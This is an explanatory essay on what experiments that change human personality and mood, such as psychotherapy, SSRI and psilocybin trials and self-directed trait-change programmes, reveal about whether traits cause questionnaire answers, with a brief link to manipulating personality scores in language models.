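# What experiments on changing human personality and mood teach about manipulating traits in language models

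## Traits, states and what counts as evidence that a trait causes behaviour

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and behave in a certain way. Psychologists usually measure traits with questionnaires and mostly use the scores to compare people. Fewer researchers try to change the scores. Therapists measure their patients' personality before and after treatment, volunteers follow programmes that aim to make them more outgoing or better organised, and laboratory researchers put people in a good mood or ask them to act like an extravert for a while. If participants then score higher on extraversion, has their extraversion changed, and if so, did that change cause the new answers?

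If extraversion is a single cause of many kinds of behaviour, a therapist who changes it changes all of them. But if it is only a label for behaviours that happen to occur together, a programme that gets people to go to parties may not change any of their other behaviour.

Researchers who alter language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face the same question. Telling a model to answer as an outgoing character can raise its extraversion score, but the higher score alone doesn't show whether the instruction changed one internal variable that shifted all the answers or affected each answer separately.

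### Traits, states and scores

A trait differs from a state, which is how someone feels or behaves now or over a short period. A shy person who chats happily all evening at a friend's wedding is in an extraverted state but is still shy the next morning.

The most widely used description of personality is the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability) and openness. The review *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents* traces these traits to two lines of work. In one, researchers searched many languages for words that describe people. In the other, they analysed existing questionnaires using factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions in the correlations among many answers. Each broad trait contains narrower ones, called facets, such as sociability within extraversion.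 The NEO-PI-R, the questionnaire used in the twin study *Personality and COMT gene*, has six facets for each trait.

Psychologists call such a questionnaire an inventory and its statements items. The ten-item inventory in *Unraveling the Relationship Between Teacher-Assigned Grades, Student Personality, and Standardized Test Scores* has only two items for extraversion, which asked pupils to rate from 1 to 5 how well "outgoing, sociable" and "reserved" described them.

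Studies usually report a change in scores as an effect size d, a difference between means divided by a standard deviation. If average extraversion rises from 3.0 to 3.3 and people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, d is 0.5. The value of d depends on which standard deviation is used. If the amounts by which people changed have a standard deviation of 0.3, dividing by that instead gives a d of 1.0 for the same result.

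A manipulation check is a separate measurement of whether a manipulation changed its intended target. Research on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves less of it for the next task, shows what happens without one. Eronen and Bringmann (2021) point out in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* that nobody had validated the tasks that were supposed to use up self-control, even though hundreds of published studies seemed to support the idea. When Wimmer and colleagues tested one of the most common tasks, crossing out letters by complicated rules, they found no evidence that it affected self-control. A large replication across many laboratories had already estimated the ego depletion effect at d = 0.04. Studies of trait change have a version of this problem that is harder to fix, because the same inventory answers often serve both as the check that a trait such as extraversion rose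 and as the outcome that the rise is supposed to explain.

### The latent-trait model and its prediction

A latent trait is an unobserved variable that, by assumption, causes the answers to a set of items. In its simplest form the model is a straight line for each item *j*:

answer to item *j* = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the average answer of people whose trait level is zero, and zero is by convention the population average. The loading is how much the answer rises for each unit of the trait. Each item has its own intercept and loading. The error covers everything else that affects the answer. In this model, people who say they like parties also tend to say they start conversations with strangers because both answers depend on the same trait. Among people with exactly the same trait level, the two answers don't correlate.

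Now let a manipulation raise the trait by an amount Δ and leave everything else alone. Errors average out to zero over many people, so the expected answers are:

- before: intercept + loading × trait
- after: intercept + loading × (trait + Δ)
- difference: loading × Δ

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) gives the same rule for a factor model of intelligence, in which n more units of the latent variable add n times an item's loading to its expected score. If three extraversion items have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, raising the trait by half a standard deviation (Δ = 0.5) should raise their scores by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20.

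We can't observe Δ directly, but the model predicts that the three rises will be in the ratio 4:3:2 whatever its size, so answers from before and after a treatment can contradict the model. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (2020) develops two formal tests of the causal interpretation. One requires at least three items and an estimate of each item's reliability, while the other doesn't require the reliability estimates.

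Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, holds that a questionnaire is a valid measure of an attribute only if the attribute causes the answers. By that standard, an extraversion inventory does not measure extraversion if the answers don't depend on it.

### Two rivals: a summary and a network

Borsboom and his co-authors draw a useful comparison with socioeconomic status, which researchers compute from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise raises someone's status score because income is part of it. The score may predict health very well, but it only summarises its components and cannot cause them. Extraversion could likewise be an average of party-going, talkativeness and cheerfulness. Borsboom (2006) makes this objection to psychologists who derive the Big Five by principal component analysis, which computes weighted sums of the answers to questionnaire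 items. Such a sum depends on the answers, so it cannot cause them. Some personality researchers are untroubled by this. *Age of Acquisition of Personality Terms* collects statements from several who doubt that the five factors are real entities, including one who thinks any choice between three, five or six broad domains will always be arbitrary.

The summary account must explain why answers to extraversion items correlate, since items with no causes in common should not. Its defenders can reply that many small causes, each affecting a few items, would produce the correlations without a single cause shared by all the items. On that view, a manipulation could raise scores on any combination of items, whatever their factor loadings.

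*Dimensions of normal personality as networks in search of equilibrium* (Cramer and colleagues, 2012) proposes that the habits and feelings that make up a trait influence one another directly. Someone who likes people goes to parties, meets more people there, and comes to like company more. Extraversion is then a name for a cluster of habits and feelings that reinforce one another. Researchers can map such a network by intervening at different points and observing what changes. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) gives the example of a chain in which *s* causes *u* and *u* causes *t*. Intervening on *s* changes all three, intervening on *u* changes *u* and *t*, and intervening on *t* changes only *t*.

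The hypothetical figures below compare the accounts. In the last column, each unit of party-going adds 0.5 units of talking to strangers, and each unit of talking to strangers adds 0.6 units of cheerfulness.

| Item | Loading in the latent-trait model | Latent trait rises by 0.5 | Only party-going changes | Party-going sets off a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I like to go to parties | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
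| I start conversations with strangers | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 |
| I am usually cheerful | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A study that reports only the total cannot distinguish the chain from the latent trait. Even the item-by-item results look somewhat similar, since both show a large rise, a medium one and a small one. A second manipulation that starts at a different item would distinguish them. If a treatment for low mood acts on cheerfulness alone, nothing else in this chain changes, whereas any manipulation that works through the latent trait should again produce changes in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2.

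Questionnaire data from a single occasion are much weaker evidence. Borsboom and his co-authors cite Wood's 1978 demonstration that coin tosses, scored as if they were test answers, fit a standard latent-variable model perfectly. In a less artificial example from Eronen, people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. Psychologists long took this as a sign of one general ability, but a model in which separate abilities strengthen each other as a child develops seems to explain the pattern at least as well.

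*Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* (Romeijn and Williamson, 2018) shows why intervening adds information that more data of the same kind cannot supply. In its example, depression is either present or absent but is not observed directly, and it affects whether a person reports fear and whether they report loathing. The model has five unknowns: how common depression is, and how likely each feeling is with and without it. The data supply only three independent frequencies, so infinitely many solutions fit. A treatment that makes depression rarer adds one unknown, how common depression is after treatment, and three new observed frequencies. There are then six frequencies for six unknowns, and outside some extreme cases the solution is unique if one assumes that the treatment helped. The argument also assumes that the treatment does not change the link between depression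 and the two feelings.

Psychologists who think traits are causes have a fair answer to much of this criticism. They can accept that a factor extracted from questionnaire answers is not a thing in the head, and propose a biological system as the common cause of those answers, as Hans Eysenck and Jeffrey Gray did. This claim is more specific, but experiments on the proposed system still have to show that the answers change together.

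### Differences between people and changes within one person

The derivation above takes loadings estimated by comparing different people at one time and uses them to make a prediction about the same people at two times. Borsboom and his co-authors argue that differences between people do not justify conclusions about change within a person. For example, the data behind the statement "Einstein would have scored lower had he been less intelligent" show only that less intelligent people score lower than he does, even though the statement sounds like a claim about what goes on inside Einstein.

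Borsboom and his co-authors say height differs from psychological traits because we know how to change it and what follows when we do. Einstein in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller man. Nobody has shown that psychological traits behave this way, and there is some reason for doubt. Molenaar and colleagues simulated people with different internal structures, some with one latent variable and others with more, yet a simple model with one or two latent variables still fitted the differences between people very well. Borsboom and his co-authors think moods and other states may well have the same structure within and between people. They are far less hopeful about stable traits, because a trait that never varies within a person cannot explain why that person's behaviour varies.

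Weinberger objected that a latent variable must act within persons if it is a cause at all. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credited the argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. The dispute affects how to interpret experiments that change traits. If the items don't change in proportion to their loadings, there may be no common cause, or there may be one that explains differences between people but works differently when a single person changes.

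### The ideal intervention and the other routes to a changed score

An experiment could settle whether a trait causes people's answers by changing the trait in a way that can affect the answers only through it. This standard comes from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* lists Woodward's conditions for a suitable intervention. For extraversion, the intervention must change extraversion, override whatever else normally sets it, not affect the answers except through extraversion, and be unrelated to any other cause of the answers. Random assignment to groups helps with the last condition but not the third, because the treated group receives the whole treatment, including any part that affects the answers directly.

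Eronen and Bringmann doubt that psychologists can meet such conditions. Experimenters cannot change a single psychological variable directly. They have to use words, tasks and situations, which change several variables at once. Philosophers call such interventions "fat-handed". A fat-handed intervention can raise an extraversion score in at least four ways without changing extraversion.

A manipulation may change answers to particular questionnaire items without changing the trait. A programme that asks people to talk to one stranger a day should raise their scores on an item about talking to strangers, even if they are no keener on parties than before. Changes on items the programme didn't target are therefore better evidence that the trait changed.

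A passing state can also change someone's score on a trait inventory. Someone who fills it in while in a good mood may rate themselves as more cheerful and sociable "in general" than they would have a week earlier. Repeating the inventory some months later helps rule this out, provided that the mood has passed by then.

People may also come to read the items differently. A man who has spent three months among very sociable people may judge "outgoing" by a stricter standard and rate himself lower, even though he now goes out more than before. Eronen notes that "impaired concentration" can mean a blank mind, intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic, and a patient could easily mean one of these before therapy and another after it. In the equation, these are changes in the intercepts and loadings. Psychologists say that a questionnaire has measurement invariance when the intercepts and loadings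 stay the same. Without it, a changed answer doesn't show how much the trait has changed, or even in which direction.

Participants may also comply with what they think the experimenter expects. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey the experimenter's hypothesis to the participant. The basic design of most research on personality change is to measure people, treat them and measure them again. This design is itself such a cue, because even "the dullest college student", Orne wrote, can tell that some change is expected.

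Orne used informal demonstrations, with three or four people to a group, to show how far participants will go. Acquaintances who had agreed to do him a favour asked "Why?" when he told them it was five push-ups, while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" Other participants received some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each needing 224 additions, and were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Orne did not think that people were simply faking. Much of the response was not conscious, and when the hypothesis became too obvious, some people biased their responses against it in an effort to be honest. In one of his earlier studies, the effect appeared only in participants who could state the hypothesis. Asking people afterwards what they had guessed is an imperfect remedy, because a participant who admits to having seen through the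 study may spoil it, which neither the participant nor the experimenter wants.

Compliance may produce the pattern that the latent-trait model predicts. People who want to show that a programme has made them more extraverted will probably exaggerate most on the items that most plainly describe an extravert, and those items are likely to have the highest loadings. Rises of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 would then fit the model without any change in the trait.

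## Psychotherapy and medication trials that measured personality

Psychotherapists and psychiatrists have given patients personality questionnaires for decades, usually as one measure among many and seldom because they hoped to change personality. Roberts, Luo and colleagues (2017) combined the results of 207 studies in *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention*. Jarrett (2017), in *A little discussed effect of therapy*, dates these studies to between 1959 and 2013. More than 20,000 people took part. Some had cognitive behavioural therapy or supportive counselling, others took antidepressants or went into hospital, and a few studies gave cognitive training or similar programmes to healthy volunteers.

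### How much the scores changed

Trait scores changed by an average of d = 0.37 over an average of 24 weeks. Emotional stability rose most, followed by extraversion. In an account of the review for clinical psychologists, Roberts reports small changes in the other traits except openness. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Counseling, antidepressants change personality (for the better), team reports*, he says that about three months of treatment raised people's self-reported emotional stability by roughly half as much as it rises over adult life.

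Grosz, Lemp and colleagues (2021), in *Personality Change Through Arts Education*, report the 0.37 as the mean change divided by the standard deviation of people's changes, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.40. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores would probably have given a smaller figure. Hengartner, von Wyl and colleagues (2020), in *Personality Traits and Psychopathology Over the Course of Six Months*, followed 47 psychotherapy patients in Zurich, whose neuroticism fell by 0.19 points on average. That is 0.33 standard deviations of the changes and 0.28 standard deviations of the scores. For openness, where the patients changed by more similar amounts, the two figures are 0.51 and 0.28. The patients also largely kept their rank order. Neuroticism before therapy correlated at 0.65 with neuroticism six months later, and the correlations for the other traits ranged from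 0.71 to 0.85.

Hengartner and colleagues had no untreated group, and they point out that their patients might have changed without treatment. People tend to start therapy when they feel unusually bad, so on average they will feel better some months later even without it, an effect called regression to the mean. The same problem applies to the 0.37, because most of the 207 studies did not randomly assign people to treatment.

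The experiments that did so suggest smaller effects. Small studies tend to report larger effects than big ones, partly because small studies that find nothing often go unpublished. After correcting for this, Grosz and colleagues report an average effect across all traits in the experiments of d = 0.13 (interval −0.10 to 0.36), so it could be zero. For emotional stability alone, the effect is 0.39 (interval 0.07 to 0.70). If the five traits counted equally, the other four would have to average only about 0.07 to bring the overall figure down to 0.13. The experiments therefore provide decent evidence that treatment raises emotional stability scores, though the size of the increase is very uncertain, and not much evidence that it changes the other Big Five traits.

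The speed of the change surprised Roberts most. By the review's estimates, most of the change came in the first month of treatment, and it levelled off after three months. Jarrett puts that point earlier, at eight weeks. Roberts writes that no existing conception of personality traits would predict such quick change. But low mood and anxiety can lift within weeks, so the speed is also consistent with the questionnaires measuring how patients felt at the time.

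Cognitive behavioural, psychodynamic and interpersonal therapies changed personality scores by about the same amount. They may work through something they have in common, but the studies averaged only 91 participants, too few to rule out real differences between therapies. Roberts takes d = 0.20 as an optimistic guess at how far therapies differ in their clinical results and thinks a study would need 400 participants to detect it. Even that looks low, because the standard calculation gives nearly 400 in each therapy group for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. Change varied more clearly with the patient's problem than with the type of therapy, and was largest in people with anxiety disorders and smallest in people with substance use problems.

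Almost all the studies relied on patients' ratings of themselves. Jarrett is somewhat reassured that only some traits improved, since people who merely wanted to look better might have raised all their scores. But patients know what therapy is for, so if they exaggerate, they will probably do it most on the items about anxiety and low mood. That would also produce a large change in emotional stability and small changes elsewhere.

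### Lifted depression or a changed trait

Neuroticism inventories ask people how often they feel sad or tense, and depression makes people feel sad and tense. Suppose a woman with average neuroticism becomes depressed and fills in the inventory at her first clinic visit. She scores high because her answers reflect how she feels that month. Six months later she has recovered, and her score is average again. Psychologists call this a state artefact because the illness distorted her first score without changing her underlying trait.

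On the rival account, cause correction, the woman was prone to distress long before she fell ill, and her depression lifted partly because treatment made her less prone to it. Jarrett describes a possibility between the two accounts as still open. The illness may really have made her more neurotic, and treatment may have returned her to her earlier self.

Roberts says that the ideal test would track depression and neuroticism together through treatment, to see whether change in one accounts for change in the other. Too few studies had done this for the review to combine them. Hengartner and colleagues found only a weak correlation between falling neuroticism and falling self-reported symptoms (r = 0.24, which in 47 people could easily be chance). This is weak evidence against the state-artefact account, because most of their patients had no psychiatric diagnosis, and so had little illness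 to recover from, and because noise in questionnaire change scores weakens correlations.

Roberts and colleagues relied on three indirect tests, none of which Roberts considers definitive. In one, they compared treated and control groups in the experiments and found that the treated groups changed more, so regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation. A state artefact is still possible, because treated patients also recover from their depression more than untreated ones do.

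They also looked at the non-clinical studies, in which healthy volunteers' scores improved too. Roberts argues that people who are not in distress have no illness to recover from, and that neither regression to the mean nor a placebo effect can explain their improvement. He seems right about illness and regression, but healthy people can also expect a programme to help them, so a placebo effect still seems possible. Jarrett adds that these studies were few and mostly short.

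In about 50 studies, researchers contacted people again after treatment ended, and the changes had lasted well over a year with no sign of fading. Roberts told the university's news bureau that therapists were therefore not just affecting people's moods. Lasting change is good evidence against the possibility that patients filled in the second questionnaire in a passing good mood. But it doesn't rule out the state-artefact account, in which the questionnaire from before treatment is the misleading one. On that account, the woman in the example would keep scoring lower than she did on her first visit for as long as she stayed well.

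### Paroxetine, cognitive therapy and placebo

Many depressed patients improve on a placebo. If neuroticism scores simply follow depression, they should fall in those patients too.

In *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009), Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues used a trial with 240 moderately to severely depressed adults. The researchers randomly assigned 120 to paroxetine, 60 to a placebo and 60 to cognitive therapy, which teaches patients to question the gloomy thoughts that keep them depressed. Paroxetine is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), an antidepressant that makes more of the chemical messenger serotonin available in the brain. According to The Carlat Psychiatry Report's *Can SSRIs Change Personality?* (2010), patients on paroxetine took 10 to 50 mg a day, and those in cognitive therapy began with two 50-minute sessions a week. Both treatments lasted 16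 weeks, and the placebo lasted eight. Patients rated their own neuroticism and extraversion on a short Big Five inventory, while clinicians rated their depression on the Hamilton scale, a standard list of symptoms.

After eight weeks, the placebo patients' depression had fallen by 1.2 standard deviations. Their neuroticism fell by only 0.18 and their extraversion rose by 0.08, and neither change was statistically significant. Such a large improvement in depression with so little change in trait scores counts against the state-artefact account. The same researchers later calculated that placebo produced 75% as much improvement in depression as paroxetine, but only 23% as much reduction in neuroticism.

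Tang and colleagues then matched each placebo patient with a paroxetine patient whose depression had improved by the same amount. The paroxetine patients reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. These ratios are imprecise because the placebo patients changed very little, so a small error in measuring their change can double or halve the ratio. A statistical adjustment gives a more dependable result. With improvement in depression held constant, paroxetine still changed neuroticism (p < .001) and extraversion (p = .002) more than placebo did. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing extra.

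Paroxetine also relieved depression more than placebo did, but this advantage was no longer significant once the researchers held constant the change in neuroticism (p = .46) or in extraversion (p = .14). They concluded that paroxetine's effect on personality is distinct from its effect on depression and perhaps contributes to it, but said the finding needed replication.

Cognitive therapy also changed both traits more than placebo did. After adjustment for depression, its advantage on neuroticism was no longer significant (p = .14), but its advantage on extraversion was, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health summary *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness*. The same summary reports that placebo patients who accepted an offer to switch to paroxetine after week eight had much larger changes in their personality scores over the next eight weeks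 than they had on placebo. By then they knew they were taking the real drug.

Among patients who had responded to paroxetine, those whose neuroticism had fallen further were less likely to relapse (p = .003). Roberts treats this as the most compelling sign that successful treatment works by changing traits. The result is suggestive, but nobody assigned patients to large or small falls in neuroticism. Those with larger falls may have recovered more completely in every respect, which could well protect against relapse by itself. In the cognitive therapy group, change in neuroticism did not predict relapse (p = .86). If lower neuroticism protects against relapse, it should do so regardless of which treatment lowered it, but this group was smaller, so a real effect may have gone undetected.

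The comparison at equal improvement has a more specific weakness. Of the 17 symptoms on the Hamilton scale, 11 are bodily symptoms, such as poor sleep, fatigue and loss of appetite, which neuroticism inventories don't measure. A patient who sleeps and eats better but still feels worthless can therefore show the same total improvement as one who feels much happier but still sleeps badly. In the 131 patients with complete data, Schalet, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, found that paroxetine reduced the psychological symptoms of depression by 0.74 standard deviations more than placebo did. The difference for bodily symptoms was 0.23, which was not significant. So the placebo patients had probably improved less in mood than the paroxetine patients they were matched with.

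Schalet and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling only for psychological symptoms, using scores from one depression scale and two anxiety scales taken before treatment and at week eight. Paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than placebo, by 0.53 standard deviations (p = .01). If neuroticism had only appeared to fall because patients temporarily felt less low or worried, this difference should have shrunk much further, so the result strengthens the original claim.

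The reverse adjustment, which held neuroticism constant, gave a less clear result this time. Paroxetine kept an advantage of 0.44 on the psychological symptoms of depression (p = .03) and of 0.46 on one of the two anxiety scales (p = .02), but lost its advantage on the other. If the drug relieved depression entirely by lowering neuroticism, those advantages should have disappeared. Schalet and colleagues note that the depression result would not be significant under a stricter threshold.

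### Adjusting for depression measured after treatment

Because patients were randomly assigned, this trial is good evidence that eight weeks of paroxetine lowered neuroticism scores more than eight weeks of placebo did. Random assignment doesn't establish whether the drug did this directly or by relieving depression. To investigate this, Tang and colleagues had to compare patients by how depressed they were after treatment, which the treatment itself had affected.

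A patient who improved a lot on placebo did so without any drug, while one who improved as much on paroxetine may have needed it, so the two are likely to be different sorts of patient. In the hypothetical trial below, paroxetine improves every patient's depression by 6 points more than placebo would and has no direct effect on neuroticism. Half the patients recover easily, and their mood has little effect on how they describe their personality. The rest recover slowly, and their mood strongly affects their answers.

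| | Improvement in depression on placebo | Improvement in depression on paroxetine | Fall in neuroticism score per point of improvement | Fall in neuroticism score on placebo | Fall in neuroticism score on paroxetine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover easily | 10 | 16 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Patients who recover slowly | 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

A researcher who matches patients whose depression improved by 10 points will pair placebo patients who recover easily with paroxetine patients who recover slowly. Neuroticism falls by 1 point in the placebo patients and by 5 in the paroxetine patients. This 4-point difference came about entirely through depression, although it looks like a large effect of the drug on personality beyond its effect on depression.

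The matched comparison can also be biased in the opposite direction, making paroxetine's direct effect look smaller than it is. Some placebo patients may have improved because they found a new job or partner, and those events may also have made them less neurotic. We can't tell from the week-eight scores which bias was larger. Adjusting for more symptoms, as Schalet and colleagues did, makes the patients more alike in mood at week eight but doesn't account for differences in why they improved.

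Measurement error causes a separate difficulty. An eight-week depression score measures mood imperfectly, so holding it constant leaves some differences in mood between the groups, and these can still affect the neuroticism answers. This might even explain why neuroticism seemed to account for the drug's effect on depression and not the reverse. Suppose paroxetine reduces general distress, and both measures reflect distress, but the neuroticism inventory does so more accurately because it doesn't ask about sleep and appetite. Holding neuroticism constant would then remove most of the drug's effect on depression, while holding the Hamilton score constant would leave much of its effect on neuroticism. This would fit the National Institute of Mental Health's suggestion that SSRIs may act on a third factor underlying both neuroticism and depression.

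The researchers also gave both questionnaires only twice, before treatment and at week eight. If they had given them every week, they could at least have seen whether neuroticism fell before depression lifted.

### An antidepressant in people who are not depressed

Another way to separate a drug's effect on neuroticism from its effect on depression is to give it to people who aren't depressed. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* (Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues, 2012) did this with 80 healthy Danes, each of whom had a parent or sibling with a history of major depression. Such relatives seemed good candidates because most earlier studies had found them more neurotic than average. For four weeks, 41 of them took 10 mg a day of escitalopram, another SSRI, and 39 took identical placebo tablets.

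Neuroticism did not change significantly more with escitalopram than with placebo. On the long Big Five inventory NEO-PI-R, it fell by 3.0 points with escitalopram and rose by 1.0 with placebo (p = .09). On an older inventory by Eysenck, it fell slightly more with placebo (p = .73). Extraversion didn't respond either. Agreeableness rose a little on the drug, but the result was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Knorr and colleagues concluded that escitalopram has no major direct effect on neuroticism.

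The Danish trial's published means and standard deviations give a rough 95% interval for the drug's effect on the NEO-PI-R, from a reduction of about 0.4 standard deviations to no reduction. In Tang's depressed patients, the corresponding difference between paroxetine and placebo was around 0.6 standard deviations. The Danish trial is therefore evidence against a direct effect that large, at least in healthy people at this dose, but it could have missed a smaller one.

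Knorr and colleagues give several reasons for caution about their result. The dose was low, several participants had little escitalopram in their blood, and Tang's patients took their drug for twice as long. More importantly, the relatives had only low to medium neuroticism, and SSRIs may reduce neuroticism only in people whose neuroticism is high. Two smaller, earlier trials in healthy volunteers found changes in narrower measures. In one, four weeks of paroxetine reduced negative feelings and increased sociable behaviour. In the other, two weeks of citalopram raised self-directedness scores.

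The Danish trial's result is compatible with both the direct account and the state-artefact account. The trial may have tested the wrong people to detect a direct effect, or the effect may have been absent because the participants were not depressed. A trial in people with high neuroticism and no depression would distinguish the two accounts much better.

### Psilocybin therapy against escitalopram

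Changing serotonin levels day by day may not be the key to changing neuroticism, because neuroticism also fell after a treatment that works quite differently. Psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, acts on the serotonin system too, but patients take it once or twice under supervision and have an intense experience lasting several hours. Erritzoe, Roseman and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*, gave it to patients whose depression had resisted other treatment. Three months later the patients had lower neuroticism and higher extraversion and openness. They all knew they were getting psilocybin, and there was no comparison group.

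*Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* (Weiss, Ginige and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised comparison in 59 patients with moderate to severe depression. Thirty took two 25 mg doses of psilocybin three weeks apart, plus daily placebo capsules. The other 29 took two 1 mg doses of psilocybin, too small to have much effect, plus daily escitalopram, first at 10 mg and then at 20 mg. Both groups received the same programme of psychological support.

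After six weeks, neuroticism had fallen in both groups, by 0.63 points on a five-point scale with psilocybin (0.54 in one of the paper's tables) and by 0.38 with escitalopram. Both groups also became more agreeable and more open. Extraversion rose by 0.38 points with psilocybin and by 0.20 with escitalopram, and only the psilocybin increase was significant. However, a change can be significant in only one group and still be about the same size in both. When Weiss and colleagues compared the groups directly, they found no significant difference on any trait.

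Weiss and colleagues say the trial was too small to detect a meaningful difference between the two treatments, so it doesn't show that they have equal effects. No group received only placebo and support, so the shared improvement could have come from the drugs, from the support, or from a bad spell ending on its own. The rise in openness on escitalopram is a hint that support contributed, because earlier research had not linked SSRIs to openness.

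Six months after treatment ended, neuroticism was still lower than at the start in both groups, by 0.47 points after psilocybin and 0.46 after escitalopram. Agreeableness also stayed higher after psilocybin, according to the paper's *Erratum* (2024). Only 46 of the 59 patients answered the six-month questionnaire, which was missing seven items because of an administrative mistake.

Before the first dose, the researchers had asked patients to rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they expected each treatment to help. In the escitalopram group, neuroticism fell by an extra 0.01 points for each additional point of expectation. A patient whose rating was 40 points higher than another's would thus show a further fall of 0.4, about as large as the group's average fall. According to the statistical model, patients who expected no benefit would not have changed significantly, although the trial included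 no such patients. In the psilocybin group, expectation made no detectable difference. This surprised Weiss and colleagues, because critics had suggested that expectation biases responses to psilocybin, and because patients in trials of either drug often work out which one they are taking. They speculate that the psilocybin experience may be dramatic enough to override patients' expectations, or that a little expectation may work as well as a lot, in which case only patients with none would have responded less.

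## Programmes in which people try to change their own traits

In those trials, any change in the patients' personality was a by-product. More recently, psychologists have designed programmes for healthy people who want to change a trait, and such people are common. *You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018) cites questionnaire studies in which 85% to 95% of participants wanted to move towards the more desirable end of each Big Five trait. When researchers simply asked people whether they would like to change anything about their personality, about two thirds said yes.

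A state artefact is much less likely in healthy volunteers than in patients. Demand characteristics are a bigger worry, because participants choose which trait to change and so know which answers would count as success.

### From small tasks to a changed trait

Participants usually first fill in a Big Five inventory and choose one or more traits to work on. In some programmes, they then write if-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions. A student who wants to be more extraverted might write, "If I arrive early for a lecture, I will talk to the person next to me."

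Other programmes offer ready-made tasks. Hudson and colleagues wrote 50 for each trait, from smiling at a stranger to volunteering to lead a group project, and split the harder ones into steps. Someone nervous about meeting new people could start by listing questions to ask, then say hello to one person, and later introduce themselves and start a conversation. Emotional stability is harder to practise because people can't stop feeling angry at will. For that trait, they chose activities that earlier studies had linked to fewer negative feelings, such as exercise, meditation and keeping a journal. Over the following weeks, participants practise, think about how it went, and rate their personality again.

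The theory behind these programmes is that repeated states can turn into a trait. If a shy student talks to a stranger every day, doing so gradually takes less effort and becomes a habit, and eventually she notices the change and describes herself as outgoing. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this could happen. One is gradual learning, as when friendly reactions reward her for speaking up. The other is reflection, when she thinks or talks about what she has done and revises her view of herself.

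That last step makes the theory hard to test with a questionnaire. Once the student thinks of herself as outgoing, she may rate herself higher on every extraversion item, including items about behaviour that hasn't changed. Her new self-image would then affect her answers in much the way a latent trait is supposed to. To find out whether anything else about her has changed, researchers need other evidence, such as observations of her behaviour or ratings by people who know her.

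### Making plans and carrying them out

Hudson and Fraley (2015), in *Volitional personality trait change*, ran two 16-week randomised experiments with students. In both, students who said at the start that they wanted more of a trait tended to report increases in it and in related everyday behaviour. The researchers also asked a randomly chosen group to set three goals a week that would bring them closer to the personality they wanted.

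In the first experiment, setting goals made no difference. Many of the goals were vague, such as "talk to more people" or "stay organized", according to a passage from the paper quoted on the website Good Medicine. In the second experiment, the researchers coached students to write down concrete steps, such as phoning a named friend to suggest lunch, and to form if-then plans. Extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability rose more in the coached group than in the control group. In its summary of the experiments, the British Psychological Society calls the changes very modest.

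The if-then plans may well explain the different results, but they were only one of three changes the researchers made between the experiments. Another was to check more regularly that students still had the same goals. The researchers did not randomly assign students to vague or specific goals within a single experiment, so any of the three changes could explain the difference, and so could chance.

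Hudson and colleagues then asked whether people have to carry out their plans or whether making them is enough. Their participants were 377 students on personality psychology courses at two American universities. Each week for 15 weeks, the students filled in a 60-item Big Five inventory, accepted one to four tasks for the traits they had chosen, and reported how often they had completed the previous week's tasks. They completed 79% of the accepted tasks at least once.

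Students who completed more tasks gained more in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. The link was too uncertain to support a conclusion for agreeableness, and it was slightly negative for openness. The statistical model predicts that a student who completed two extraversion tasks a week would gain 0.17 standard deviations in extraversion over the 15 weeks (95% interval 0.03 to 0.31), while one who completed none would lose 0.04 standard deviations a month. Overall, hard tasks worked no better than easy ones.

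On average across the traits, the number of tasks a student accepted was unrelated to change. When the researchers held the number of completed tasks constant, students who had accepted more tasks showed less growth in every trait except openness. Hudson and colleagues suggest that accepting tasks and failing to complete them may backfire, perhaps because repeated failure convinces people that they are even less extraverted than they thought. The evidence for this harm is weak because the numbers of extraversion tasks that students accepted and completed correlated at 0.90, so the estimate depends heavily on the few students who accepted many tasks and completed unusually few.

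Hudson and colleagues describe their data as correlational, because every student received the programme and students were not randomly assigned to complete the tasks. A student who was already becoming more outgoing because she had made friends in a new flat would find it easier to introduce herself to people. She would therefore complete more tasks, and her extraversion score would rise even if the tasks did nothing. A light workload might also make a student calmer and let her complete more tasks.

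Hudson and colleagues argue that the expectation of change cannot by itself explain the results, since students who accepted tasks without completing them were in the same programme and didn't improve. But completing a task gives someone a good reason to believe they are changing. The researchers concede this, and propose comparing real tasks with "placebo challenges" that should have no effect on the trait.

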